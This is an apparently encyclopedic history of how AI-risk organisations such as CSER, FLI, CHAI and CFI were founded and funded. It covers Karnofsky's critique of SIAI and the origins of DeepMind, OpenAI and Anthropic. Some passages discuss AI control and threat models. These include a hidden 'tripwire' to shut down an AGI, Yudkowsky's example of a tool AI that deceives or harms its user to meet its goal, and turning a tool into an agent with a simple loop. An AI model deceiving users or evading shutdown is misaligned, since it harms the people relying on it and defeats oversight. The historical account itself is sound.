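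These replies support the claim that such machines are possible, but do not show when they would arrive or that they would do harm. Price agreed that he had seen no strong case for Tallinn's level of pessimism. He needed only enough doubt to justify research, and he borrowed Tallinn's comparison with wearing a seat belt. But people know how car crashes happen and that belts usually help, while Karnofsky had objected in 2011 that nobody knew this much about AI.

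CSER's aims were also narrower than Bostrom's, whose definition of existential risk had included a permanent failure to reach posthumanity. Price defined existential risks roughly as catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", and CSER at first left out asteroids and volcanoes because scientists had studied them better. *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's later case study for a national assessment of research, describes CSER's subject as human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Someone with no interest in human enhancement could support these aims. But Adrian Currie and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER still used Bostrom's wider wording, including the loss of future potential, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*.

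CSER had no premises or long-term funding when Cambridge announced it. Price soon asked FHI, CSER's older counterpart in Oxford, for help. In January 2013 they applied together for a European grant to create "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Bostrom, Price, Rees and the economist Partha Dasgupta as joint leaders. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a 2013 FHI progress report, adds that Tallinn paid CSER's first costs and that an FHI manager would run it part-time for its first six to twelve months. Rees and Price gave CSER its standing in Cambridge, but people who already worked for Bostrom did much of the work of setting it up.

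### Tegmark's contacts

Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spoke at a Singularity Summit. He later visited MIRI while promoting his book *Our Mathematical Universe* and asked how he could help. In spring 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the Boston area with Tallinn, Meia Chita-Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student at Harvard.

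The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2014), in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts*, wrote that FLI's mission was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and to develop "optimistic visions of the future". FLI's interests included biotechnology and autonomous weapons, but an early description preserved in a start-up directory's entry, *Future of Life Institute*, says that it was concentrating on human-level AI. The same description referred readers to Tegmark's Summit talk for more information.

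FLI was a volunteer organisation whose meetings brought together scientists and members of the rationalist community. It considered itself a sister organisation of FHI, CSER and MIRI. MIRI announced in mid-2014 that it would leave outreach and strategic research to the other three and work on the technical problem.

Tegmark contributed mainly through the people he knew. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman joined FLI's advisory board. Alda chaired the launch event at MIT in May.

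A few weeks before the launch, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published an article about AI, which appeared in HuffPost in April as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) and in *The Independent* on 1 May. They used the film *Transcendence* to warn readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and cited Good on machines that redesign themselves and Vinge on the singularity. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They expected its short-term effects to depend on who controlled it, and its long-term effects to depend on whether it could be controlled at all.

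The article mattered because Hawking was one of the best-known scientists in the world. It contained no new argument, and Russell was the only one of the four writers who worked on AI. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside a few small institutes, and named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. Tegmark ran FLI, and Hawking and Russell advised it, so the article also publicised their own organisation.

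### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (FLI, 2015) gives the purpose as finding research directions that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The organisers invited no journalists, and nobody could pass on what a speaker said without permission. They made the event public only after it had ended.

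*Slides online from The Future of AI* names Elon Musk, all three founders of DeepMind, and the AI researchers Margaret Boden and Thomas Dietterich among the guests. Boden and Dietterich had served on the AAAI panel, and its co-chair Selman also attended. FLI's group photograph also shows Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Vinge. The last three had taken part in the Extropians' debate about the singularity in 1998 and were now discussing the subject with leading AI researchers.

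Afterwards FLI published an open letter that recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". The signers wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They attached a list of research priorities, which Russell and Tegmark had written with Daniel Dewey of FHI. It covered AI's effects on jobs, law and weapons, and divided the technical work into four problems:

- Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified.
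- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification does not behave in ways that nobody wanted.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct a system after it has started to run.

The list also recommended studying superintelligence as a longer-term question.

Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich all signed the letter, which they could do without changing their minds. The AAAI panel had already favoured research on verification in 2009, and a sceptic about the intelligence explosion could agree with every sentence of the letter. Later in 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in *Rise of Concerns about AI* that such an explosion conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits of learning and reasoning. They still thought people should study the risks of AI, including the risk that a machine carries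 out an instruction too literally.

Burden and colleagues credit Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the rapid progress of neural networks after 2012 with attracting researchers and money to AI risk. Expectations of AI were also high. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) cites a survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013 in which the median answer gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Bostrom co-wrote the survey.

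On 15 January 2015 FLI announced that Musk would give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. It received about 300 applications, and in July it announced grants totalling about $7 million to 37 projects. The money came from part of Musk's gift and a contribution from Open Philanthropy, and FLI kept the rest of the gift for later.

The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. MIRI received $250,000. Together these grants made up about a quarter of the total, and most of the rest went to university researchers with no futurist background. Their projects included teaching AI systems to learn human preferences by observation and to explain their decisions, and keeping weapons under human control. FLI distributed about $2 million more from Musk's gift in 2018. It also organised the 2017 conference that produced the Asilomar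 principles and the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development.

### Two centres for AI alone

Two university centres devoted solely to AI opened in 2016. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August. Its stated goal is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems", and its technical programme is based on designing machines that are uncertain about what people want.

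Russell had professional authority that the earlier founders lacked. He and Peter Norvig had written the standard textbook on AI. In its first edition, published in 1995, five years before SIAI existed, they asked what would happen if the field succeeded. The third edition, published in 2009, discussed Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI and Omohundro's argument about the drives of self-improving machines. Russell had therefore asked the question before he met the futurists, but he used their work to develop it. Selman and Michael Wellman, who had both been on the AAAI panel, joined CHAI as senior researchers from other universities.

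In October Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in Cambridge, with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Price was its academic director. According to *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, the university's report of the launch, CFI would "explore the implications of AI for human civilisation". Its first projects included work on autonomous weapons, trust and transparency, and responsible innovation. Boden, who sat on its advisory board, warned at the launch that people might rely uncritically on machines with serious limitations, a danger almost opposite to that of superintelligence.

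CFI linked Cambridge with Oxford, Berkeley and Imperial College London. Bostrom led the work at Oxford and Russell led the work at Berkeley. Most of CHAI's first funding came from Open Philanthropy, but the Leverhulme Trust and FLI also gave it money. By the end of 2016, the same few people were connected with nearly all of these organisations.

### How independent were the new organisations?

GCRI depended least on the futurist network at its founding. Its founders met through their profession, and the Hawking article's list of institutes did not include GCRI. CHAI had its own scientific basis in Russell's work, but he and some of its funders already belonged to the circle around FHI and FLI. CFI grew out of CSER. CSER and FLI depended on the network most. Tallinn paid some of the first costs of both, and he would probably not have raised the subject with Price without Yudkowsky's posts.

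The new founders also reused existing arguments. Cambridge's announcement of CSER opened with Good's intelligence explosion. In his essay, Price warned of a machine that seizes the world's resources to make furniture, a version of Bostrom's paperclip example. Pueyo argues that authors had followed Yudkowsky since 2001 in dividing future superintelligences into hostile and friendly ones. According to Pueyo, they therefore treated the danger as a technical fault and ignored the economic system in which companies build AI. This criticism fits MIRI and the early arguments for CSER better than it fits CFI, whose projects dealt with regulation and democracy from the start.

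The founders did not adopt most of the futurists' hopes. None of the five organisations made human enhancement or the arrival of the Singularity one of its aims. Rees had publicly mocked belief in the Singularity nine years before he co-founded CSER. He could work with Tallinn because they agreed that new technology might end human history, though they disagreed about which technology was most likely to do it.

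The newcomers also formed their own views. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh edited a journal issue on catastrophic risk, much of which came from CSER's first conference. Their introduction quotes contributors who called speculation about general AI premature and a distraction from the machines already in use. The editors agreed that focusing too much on some risks can hide others, but thought that researchers could study both.

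## Who paid for the early organisations, and what did the money change?

For their first ten years or more, the organisations working on AI risk had little money. The Singularity Institute (SIAI, later MIRI) depended on gifts from people who had made fortunes in technology. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) depended mostly on funding from an Oxford school and an insurance company. From 2016 the largest grants to both came from Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

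Funding limited how many researchers FHI and SIAI could hire and drew FHI into some work it cared less about, but there is little sign that it changed either organisation's view of AI. The biggest change of mind came from a donor, Holden Karnofsky. In 2012, while at GiveWell, he advised people not to give to SIAI. In 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy when it gave SIAI, by then renamed MIRI, the largest grant it had yet received.

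The main sums come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Sandberg's final report on FHI and Open Philanthropy's grant pages.

| Years | Giver | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Peter Thiel, matching other donors | SIAI | up to $100,000 |
| 2006–12 | Oxford Martin School | FHI | £1.3 million |
| 2010–11 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, matching other donors | SIAI | up to $125,000 |
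| 2012–14 | Oxford Martin School | FHI | £1.2 million |
| 2013–16 | Amlin | FHI | £0.9 million |
| 2014 | Jed McCaleb | MIRI | $500,000 in cryptocurrency |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £1.6 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | MIRI | $763,970 in cryptocurrency |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | £13.3 million |
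| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years |

For 2019 the *Timeline* has a lower figure, $2,112,500, but Open Philanthropy's own page gives $2,652,500.

### Gifts from technologists

Brian Atkins paid SIAI's first costs. In the winter of 2005, Thiel made an offer that began years of support, and Tallinn and Evans made a similar offer five years later. SIAI's budget for 2009 was only $541,080, so the $118,803 that a contractor stole equalled more than a fifth of a year's budget.

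Rich supporters did not necessarily share SIAI's views. In 2012 Karnofsky looked for public statements in which Thiel or Ray Kurzweil endorsed SIAI's case for Friendly AI, and found none. Their talks at the Singularity Summit suggested to him that they disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to trust openness and strong institutions.

Tallinn shared SIAI's fears. In his exchange with Karnofsky (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he compared himself to a terminally ill patient who will try anything that might work. He wanted SIAI to raise the alarm and also build safety tools, such as a "tripwire", a hidden mechanism that shuts an AGI down if it behaves unexpectedly. But he thought SIAI had enough money for its work at the time.

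Later gifts often came from cryptocurrency. McCaleb had created the Ripple payment system, and Buterin had co-founded Ethereum. MIRI raised more than $2.5 million from over 300 donors in its fundraiser at the end of 2017, and $951,817 from 348 donors a year later. Cryptocurrency prices had crashed in between, which probably explains much of the drop in donations.

### A school, an insurer and the need for papers

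According to Sandberg, 60% of FHI's income between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had funded. Another 20% came from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums he lists total a little over £4 million. His percentages add up to 100, so they seem to leave out research grants such as the European Union's money for the ENHANCE project.

Amlin, a reinsurance company, brought FHI a problem from the insurance industry. Insurers rely on the same few catastrophe models, so a mistake in one model could hurt many insurers at once. The two organisations studied this risk and by 2015 had a method for scoring it. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it on to another Oxford institute.

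FHI's need for academic grants had drawn it into less relevant work. Sandberg quotes a commenter from the time who blamed this on a lack of unrestricted gifts and feared that private donors would then see the work as a reason not to give. Hiring also suffered, because new researchers had to produce work that other academics, including those on the appointment panels, would understand.

The same pressure led FHI to build an academic record. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers and five books. SIAI had produced far less when Karnofsky evaluated it.

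### How effective altruism took up AI risk

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good, and part of it grew out of the circle around SIAI. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalls meeting people from that circle in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. They included Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, who pointed him to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk does the most good.

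Charity was not yet a main subject for this group. LessWrong published an article on generous and effective giving in mid-2010 and held an essay contest on efficient charity later that year. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which promote effective giving and careers, hired full-time staff in 2012. The name "effective altruism" became common in 2013. Part of the movement was therefore concerned about AI before the movement had a name. Many other members came to the movement through GiveWell's recommended charities and had no connection with SIAI.

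Readers had been asking GiveWell about SIAI for some time. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame people laughed at the subject. He still did not think SIAI was a good choice for donors.

Nick Beckstead, who later worked at FHI, disagreed in the comments. He noted that a voter in some American swing states has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, and argued that such long odds alone do not make it irrational to vote. He then imagined a donation with the same chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point:

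1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

With seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives on average, not counting future generations. Beckstead thought that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly achieve this.

Karnofsky replied that he would pay to remove a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He did not trust them for SIAI, because he could not say its chance of success was above any particular number. He thought giving anyway would mean falling for "Pascal's mugging", in which a huge promised benefit makes up for having no evidence. Beckstead thought people could often set a minimum probability even when they could not estimate the exact one. They disagreed about whether anyone could do so for a particular charity.

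### Karnofsky's objections of 2012

Karnofsky interviewed SIAI's staff in February 2011. The activities they listed included a plan for a panel of experts to sort out the research on subjects such as diet, which had little to do with AI (Karnofsky, 2011). In May 2012 he published a full critique on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which made three objections to SIAI's argument.

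Karnofsky began by supposing that SIAI had built a superintelligence with goals it believed to be Friendly, and that a hundred highly qualified people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. The proof might contain an error or use a bad definition of safety, or the machine might be wrong about the world. SIAI believed that a small error could be fatal, and nobody would have tested the theory in practice. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure.

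He also thought SIAI had overlooked a safer kind of machine. Google Maps compares routes and shows the best one, but does not drive the car. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would best serve a given aim, but they differ in the next step:

- A tool shows the user the action, its likely results and the alternatives.
- An agent carries out the action.

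Karnofsky argued that a tool has no wishes and so no reason to deceive anyone. He suggested that people could use a very capable tool to study Friendliness and to test goals before giving them to an agent.

His last objection was that SIAI's scenario was too specific. He thought specialised programs might change the world beyond recognition before anyone built an AGI. Programmers might also make a machine behave well as a normal part of making it useful. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant at more than 90%.

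The rest of Karnofsky's critique was about SIAI as an organisation. He thought its staff had few impressive achievements or endorsements, seldom tested themselves against results, and believed without good evidence that they were unusually rational. They also seemed to him to spend most of their time on things other than AI or its theory. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

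### The argument over tool AI

Yudkowsky answered the objection about tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). A tool still has to understand what the user wants, predict the world, search for plans and explain them, and each of these steps can go wrong. In an example he took from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and a machine designed only to give its user accurate beliefs predicts that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the prediction correct and ends the disease at no cost. A machine designed to produce good results may instead tell the user something false because saying it leads to a good result.

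People often couldn't check the advice. If a machine recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer, nobody could confirm unaided that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take nearly the same experts as building a safe agent. He added that much software already acts without human approval, such as the programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or trade shares in microseconds.

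Tallinn had argued more simply in 2011 that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by connecting it to a short program that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and carries that step out. Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that such a machine would be very dangerous and that research on Friendliness would not help much once it existed. Tallinn thought the research could still help if it let somebody build a Friendly AI first.

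Yudkowsky did not rule out that a tool might be the best design, and Karnofsky accepted that some people would want to build agents to gain power. Much therefore depended on whether engineers would find tools or agents easier and more useful to build, and neither man had much evidence about that in 2012.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that experts would support an important argument if it was right. Few experts supported SIAI, so he supposed that they had strong objections they had not bothered to write down. He thought their main objection was probably about the difference between tools and agents.

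After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly had no interest in the question, and some avoided it for fear of looking unserious, but they seemed to have no specific objections. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then made arguments that Karnofsky considered very similar to MIRI's. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but Stuart Russell agreed with its central concern, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher defend the distinction between tools and agents. Reports from the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico convinced him that AI researchers had no hidden objections.

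He also learned more about the technology. He came to think that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, might make agents much easier to build than tools. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it hard to see how a program reached its answers. Both developments weakened his 2012 case. MIRI had also become better run.

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. This is a good reason to stop treating the experts' silence as evidence against MIRI. The lack of a rebuttal is only weak evidence that MIRI was right, because researchers are unlikely to have an answer to an argument they have never studied.

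Karnofsky also decided to give more weight to the views of effective altruists, whose early warning about AI had impressed him. By then he shared a house with Beckstead, but he thought his social circle had influenced him only slightly. He did not adopt all of the effective altruists' ideas. In a conversation recorded by Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), he said that the right focus was global catastrophic risks, not only existential risks.

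### Paying for research the funder doubted

Open Philanthropy, which began as a project of GiveWell, joined Elon Musk in funding the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research grants. It also gave the institute $100,000 for general costs, though it had some reservations about the institute's plans.

MIRI was harder to judge. In 2016 four technical advisers and eight outside academics helped review five of its recent results. Daniel Dewey, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours on its research plans. Open Philanthropy judged the results, taken together, to be comparable to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence about its progress.

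Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. It wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the alignment problem, to allow for the possibility that its own judgement was wrong, and to pay for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September and said the money would help to double its research team again. On the same day Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*.

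Open Philanthropy made the next grant after a leading machine learning researcher gave a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but thought it had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its four grants to MIRI from 2016 to 2020 totalled about $14.6 million.

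### Did the donors change the aims?

MIRI's reforms began before Karnofsky's critique. Muehlhauser had taken over in November 2011, and SIAI announced the separate Center for Applied Rationality three days before the critique appeared. Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed with much of it, so the critique may have sped up later changes. In a published conversation with Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy, 2013), he said MIRI was running small pilot projects to see what worked in research and outreach. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that SIAI ran too few such tests. Karnofsky had not yet given the organisation a grant, so his criticism probably had more effect than the money.

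Open Philanthropy's grants did not give it control over MIRI's research either. In 2016 it hoped that MIRI's new machine learning work would be more useful than MIRI's older mathematics. MIRI scaled that work back in July 2017, after two researchers left and another took leave, and Open Philanthropy increased its support three months later. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default, and received two more grants. Those grants kept MIRI's unusual approach going, but outsiders could no longer read much of the research the money funded.

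People also moved from the organisations to their funder. Muehlhauser left MIRI for Open Philanthropy in 2015, and Beckstead and Dewey joined it from FHI. Beckstead led the investigation into the 2016 grant to MIRI. These hires gave the funder staff who understood the research, but made it less independent of the people it was judging.

Open Philanthropy's money meant that FHI no longer had to chase academic grants. The £13.3 million grant was more than three times the income Sandberg lists for 2005 to 2016, and the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Staff could set up their own research groups, and FHI started a programme for young researchers and scholarships for doctoral students. But the faculty had limited capacity to hire and then froze hiring, so a large part of the grant remained unspent.

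### FTX and Coefficient Giving

In 2022 effective altruists briefly had a second large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, who owned most of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for the FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran. The fund committed more than $160 million to work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term concerns. FTX went bankrupt that November because it could not repay its customers, and the fund's staff resigned. Many projects lost money they had expected, and the bankruptcy estate asked some charities to return money they had received. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

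The collapse damaged effective altruism's reputation and left the movement more dependent on Open Philanthropy. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving because it was now working with wealthy donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy* notes that the web address of the 2019 grant to MIRI now leads to a Coefficient Giving page. Having more donors makes the field less dependent on one fortune, but it still depends on one group's judgement if those donors all follow the same advisers.

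## How did AI companies grow out of the same circles?

Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn both matched donations to the Singularity Institute (SIAI) and invested in companies that set out to build AGI. Thiel backed DeepMind and OpenAI, and Tallinn backed DeepMind and Anthropic. Each company had founders who took AI risk seriously, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic gave the danger as a reason to build advanced AI themselves.

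### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Shane Legg was the link between DeepMind and SIAI, which gave him a $10,000 prize for the doctorate he finished in 2008, according to *Shane Legg*, a copy of Wikipedia's article. Legg had already told Yudkowsky that anyone who waited for a theory of Friendly AI would probably lose the race. In a 2009 blog post, which *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes, he wrote that SIAI seemed to want a single, centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design, and that betting on "one horse" meant almost certain failure. He preferred a parent organisation that would back several teams, as a venture capital firm does, and drop the ones that stalled. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the priority would be to make its design as safe as possible.

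Legg explained his hurry that October in a talk to UKH+, a British transhumanist group. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarises the talk. Legg expected that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like designs for AGI, that the promising ones would get access to the largest supercomputers, and that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI. Wood could think of two responses, moving researchers into Friendly AI, which looked very hard, or assuming that AGI would come later, which looked reckless.

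Legg chose to found a company. He had met Demis Hassabis, a game designer turned neuroscientist, at University College London in 2009, and they started DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the next year. McDowell (2026) reports that Hassabis remembers the pitch to investors as "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." The slogan doesn't mention safety, but in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century.

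Few investors in 2010 would pay for research on AGI. *Book Review*, a blog post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, recounts how the company's founders met one who would. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel, who invested.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also competed for the company, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. The founders asked for safety terms as well as money. Suleyman pressed hardest for a board to oversee ethics and safety, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's history. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that the terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Google agreed to the board but never published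 its membership, so outsiders could not judge whether it restrained anyone.

### OpenAI's reasons for joining the race

Musk and Sam Altman had both praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At the end of the second part, he thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, among others, for reading drafts. Altman was therefore discussing the subject with people close to SIAI and GiveWell months before he proposed a laboratory.

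Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk on 25 May 2015 to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI". He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so he wrote that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world, and said the project would support all regulation.

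The argument leaves out the effect of one more competitor. Let q be the chance of a good outcome if only the existing companies compete, and p the chance if a more careful newcomer reaches AGI first. The newcomer wins with probability r. But its entry also makes everyone hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by d, whoever wins. Entering the race changes the chance of a good outcome by

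r × (p − q) − d.

If p is 80%, q is 60% and r is one in four, the newcomer adds five percentage points, and its entry does harm if the extra hurry subtracts more than that. In his email, Altman considered only the gain from the newcomer's entry.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' messages public. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the trial exhibits, which show that safety was part of the plan from the start. In June 2015 Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" and proposed that five people, including Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology. In October he suggested a safety board as a "second key" for any release that could be dangerous. In November he promised bylaws requiring the directors' consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

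The same messages show how much the founders thought about DeepMind. Musk's first idea for OpenAI's name was "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit that would develop AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". It expected to publish most of its research and to share any patents. The announcement's main limit on openness was the word "safely", which is missing from the copy now on OpenAI's website. That copy says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) both recorded the original wording, "as is possible safely", at the time.

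Within a month, two of the founders agreed in private that this openness should not last. In January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might be "actually very dangerous". He linked to an essay on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular in the rationalist community. The essay argued that if AI improves very suddenly and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps whoever is least scrupulous and has the most computers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that OpenAI should become less open as AGI came closer, and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing helped with recruitment for now.

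This exchange is good evidence that AI risk writing shaped how the founders reasoned, and it also shows a problem with their public argument. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted an answer for *Wired* in which many AI systems of similar ability would keep any one bad actor in check. That balance depends on gradual progress, because in a sudden takeoff the first system would far surpass the others.

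### Who would control AGI?

The announcement mentioned $1 billion in commitments. Musk had asked for that figure because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to an OpenAI statement described in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

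By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more resources. Sutskever told Musk in July that faster computers had driven recent progress, and that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He guessed that hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. Musk had written in December 2016 that choosing a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". The founders began to negotiate the terms of a for-profit company, and one draft gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each.

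Brockman and Sutskever then drew back. They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and said the proposed structure could make him the dictator. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AGI was really his main motive. Musk ended the talks the same day and left the board in February 2018. Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a company, according to a September 2017 message summarised in the Verge's list. His organisation, Open Philanthropy, had given OpenAI $30 million that year in return for a board seat.

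In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and warned that the late stages of development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a careful project with good values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This commitment directly addressed the danger of racing, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough. Four months later, Altman sent Musk the terms for a profit-making partnership, which advised investors to think of their money as a donation. OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019, with a cap on returns, and Microsoft invested that year.

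Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted this advisory finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its original promises (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

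The trial is therefore more useful as a source of documents than as a verdict on OpenAI's history. Altman testified that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The 2017 emails support that as a motive for Brockman and Sutskever. The testimony is weaker evidence of Altman's own motive, because he was defending himself in court and had wanted the top job too.

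Musk's 2024 complaint quotes OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation as saying that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The Verge quotes a promise that AGI will benefit "all of humanity" from articles of incorporation that it dates to December 2015, but that wording probably comes from a later amendment. If so, the original legal promise was closer to Musk's account of it.

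### Anthropic's split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic. He had known the arguments about AI risk since at least 2011, when he took part in Karnofsky's call with Tallinn about SIAI. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, also invested.

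Anthropic announced that it would build "more reliable, general AI systems". Dario Amodei later explained that the group shared two beliefs: that models would keep improving as they grew, and that somebody had to work on their safety as well as their size. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that they had left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft. He said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to pursue your own with people you trust. These accounts come from people who had left OpenAI and become its competitors.

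Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) made a new argument for building powerful AI. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so studying them requires access to those models, which are expensive. A company that has them can also influence the rest of the industry. Unlike Altman's 2015 argument, this one requires Anthropic only to stay close to the front, not to reach AGI first. Staying there still adds to the competition, and Anthropic acknowledged that doing so might hasten dangerous technology. It had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it.

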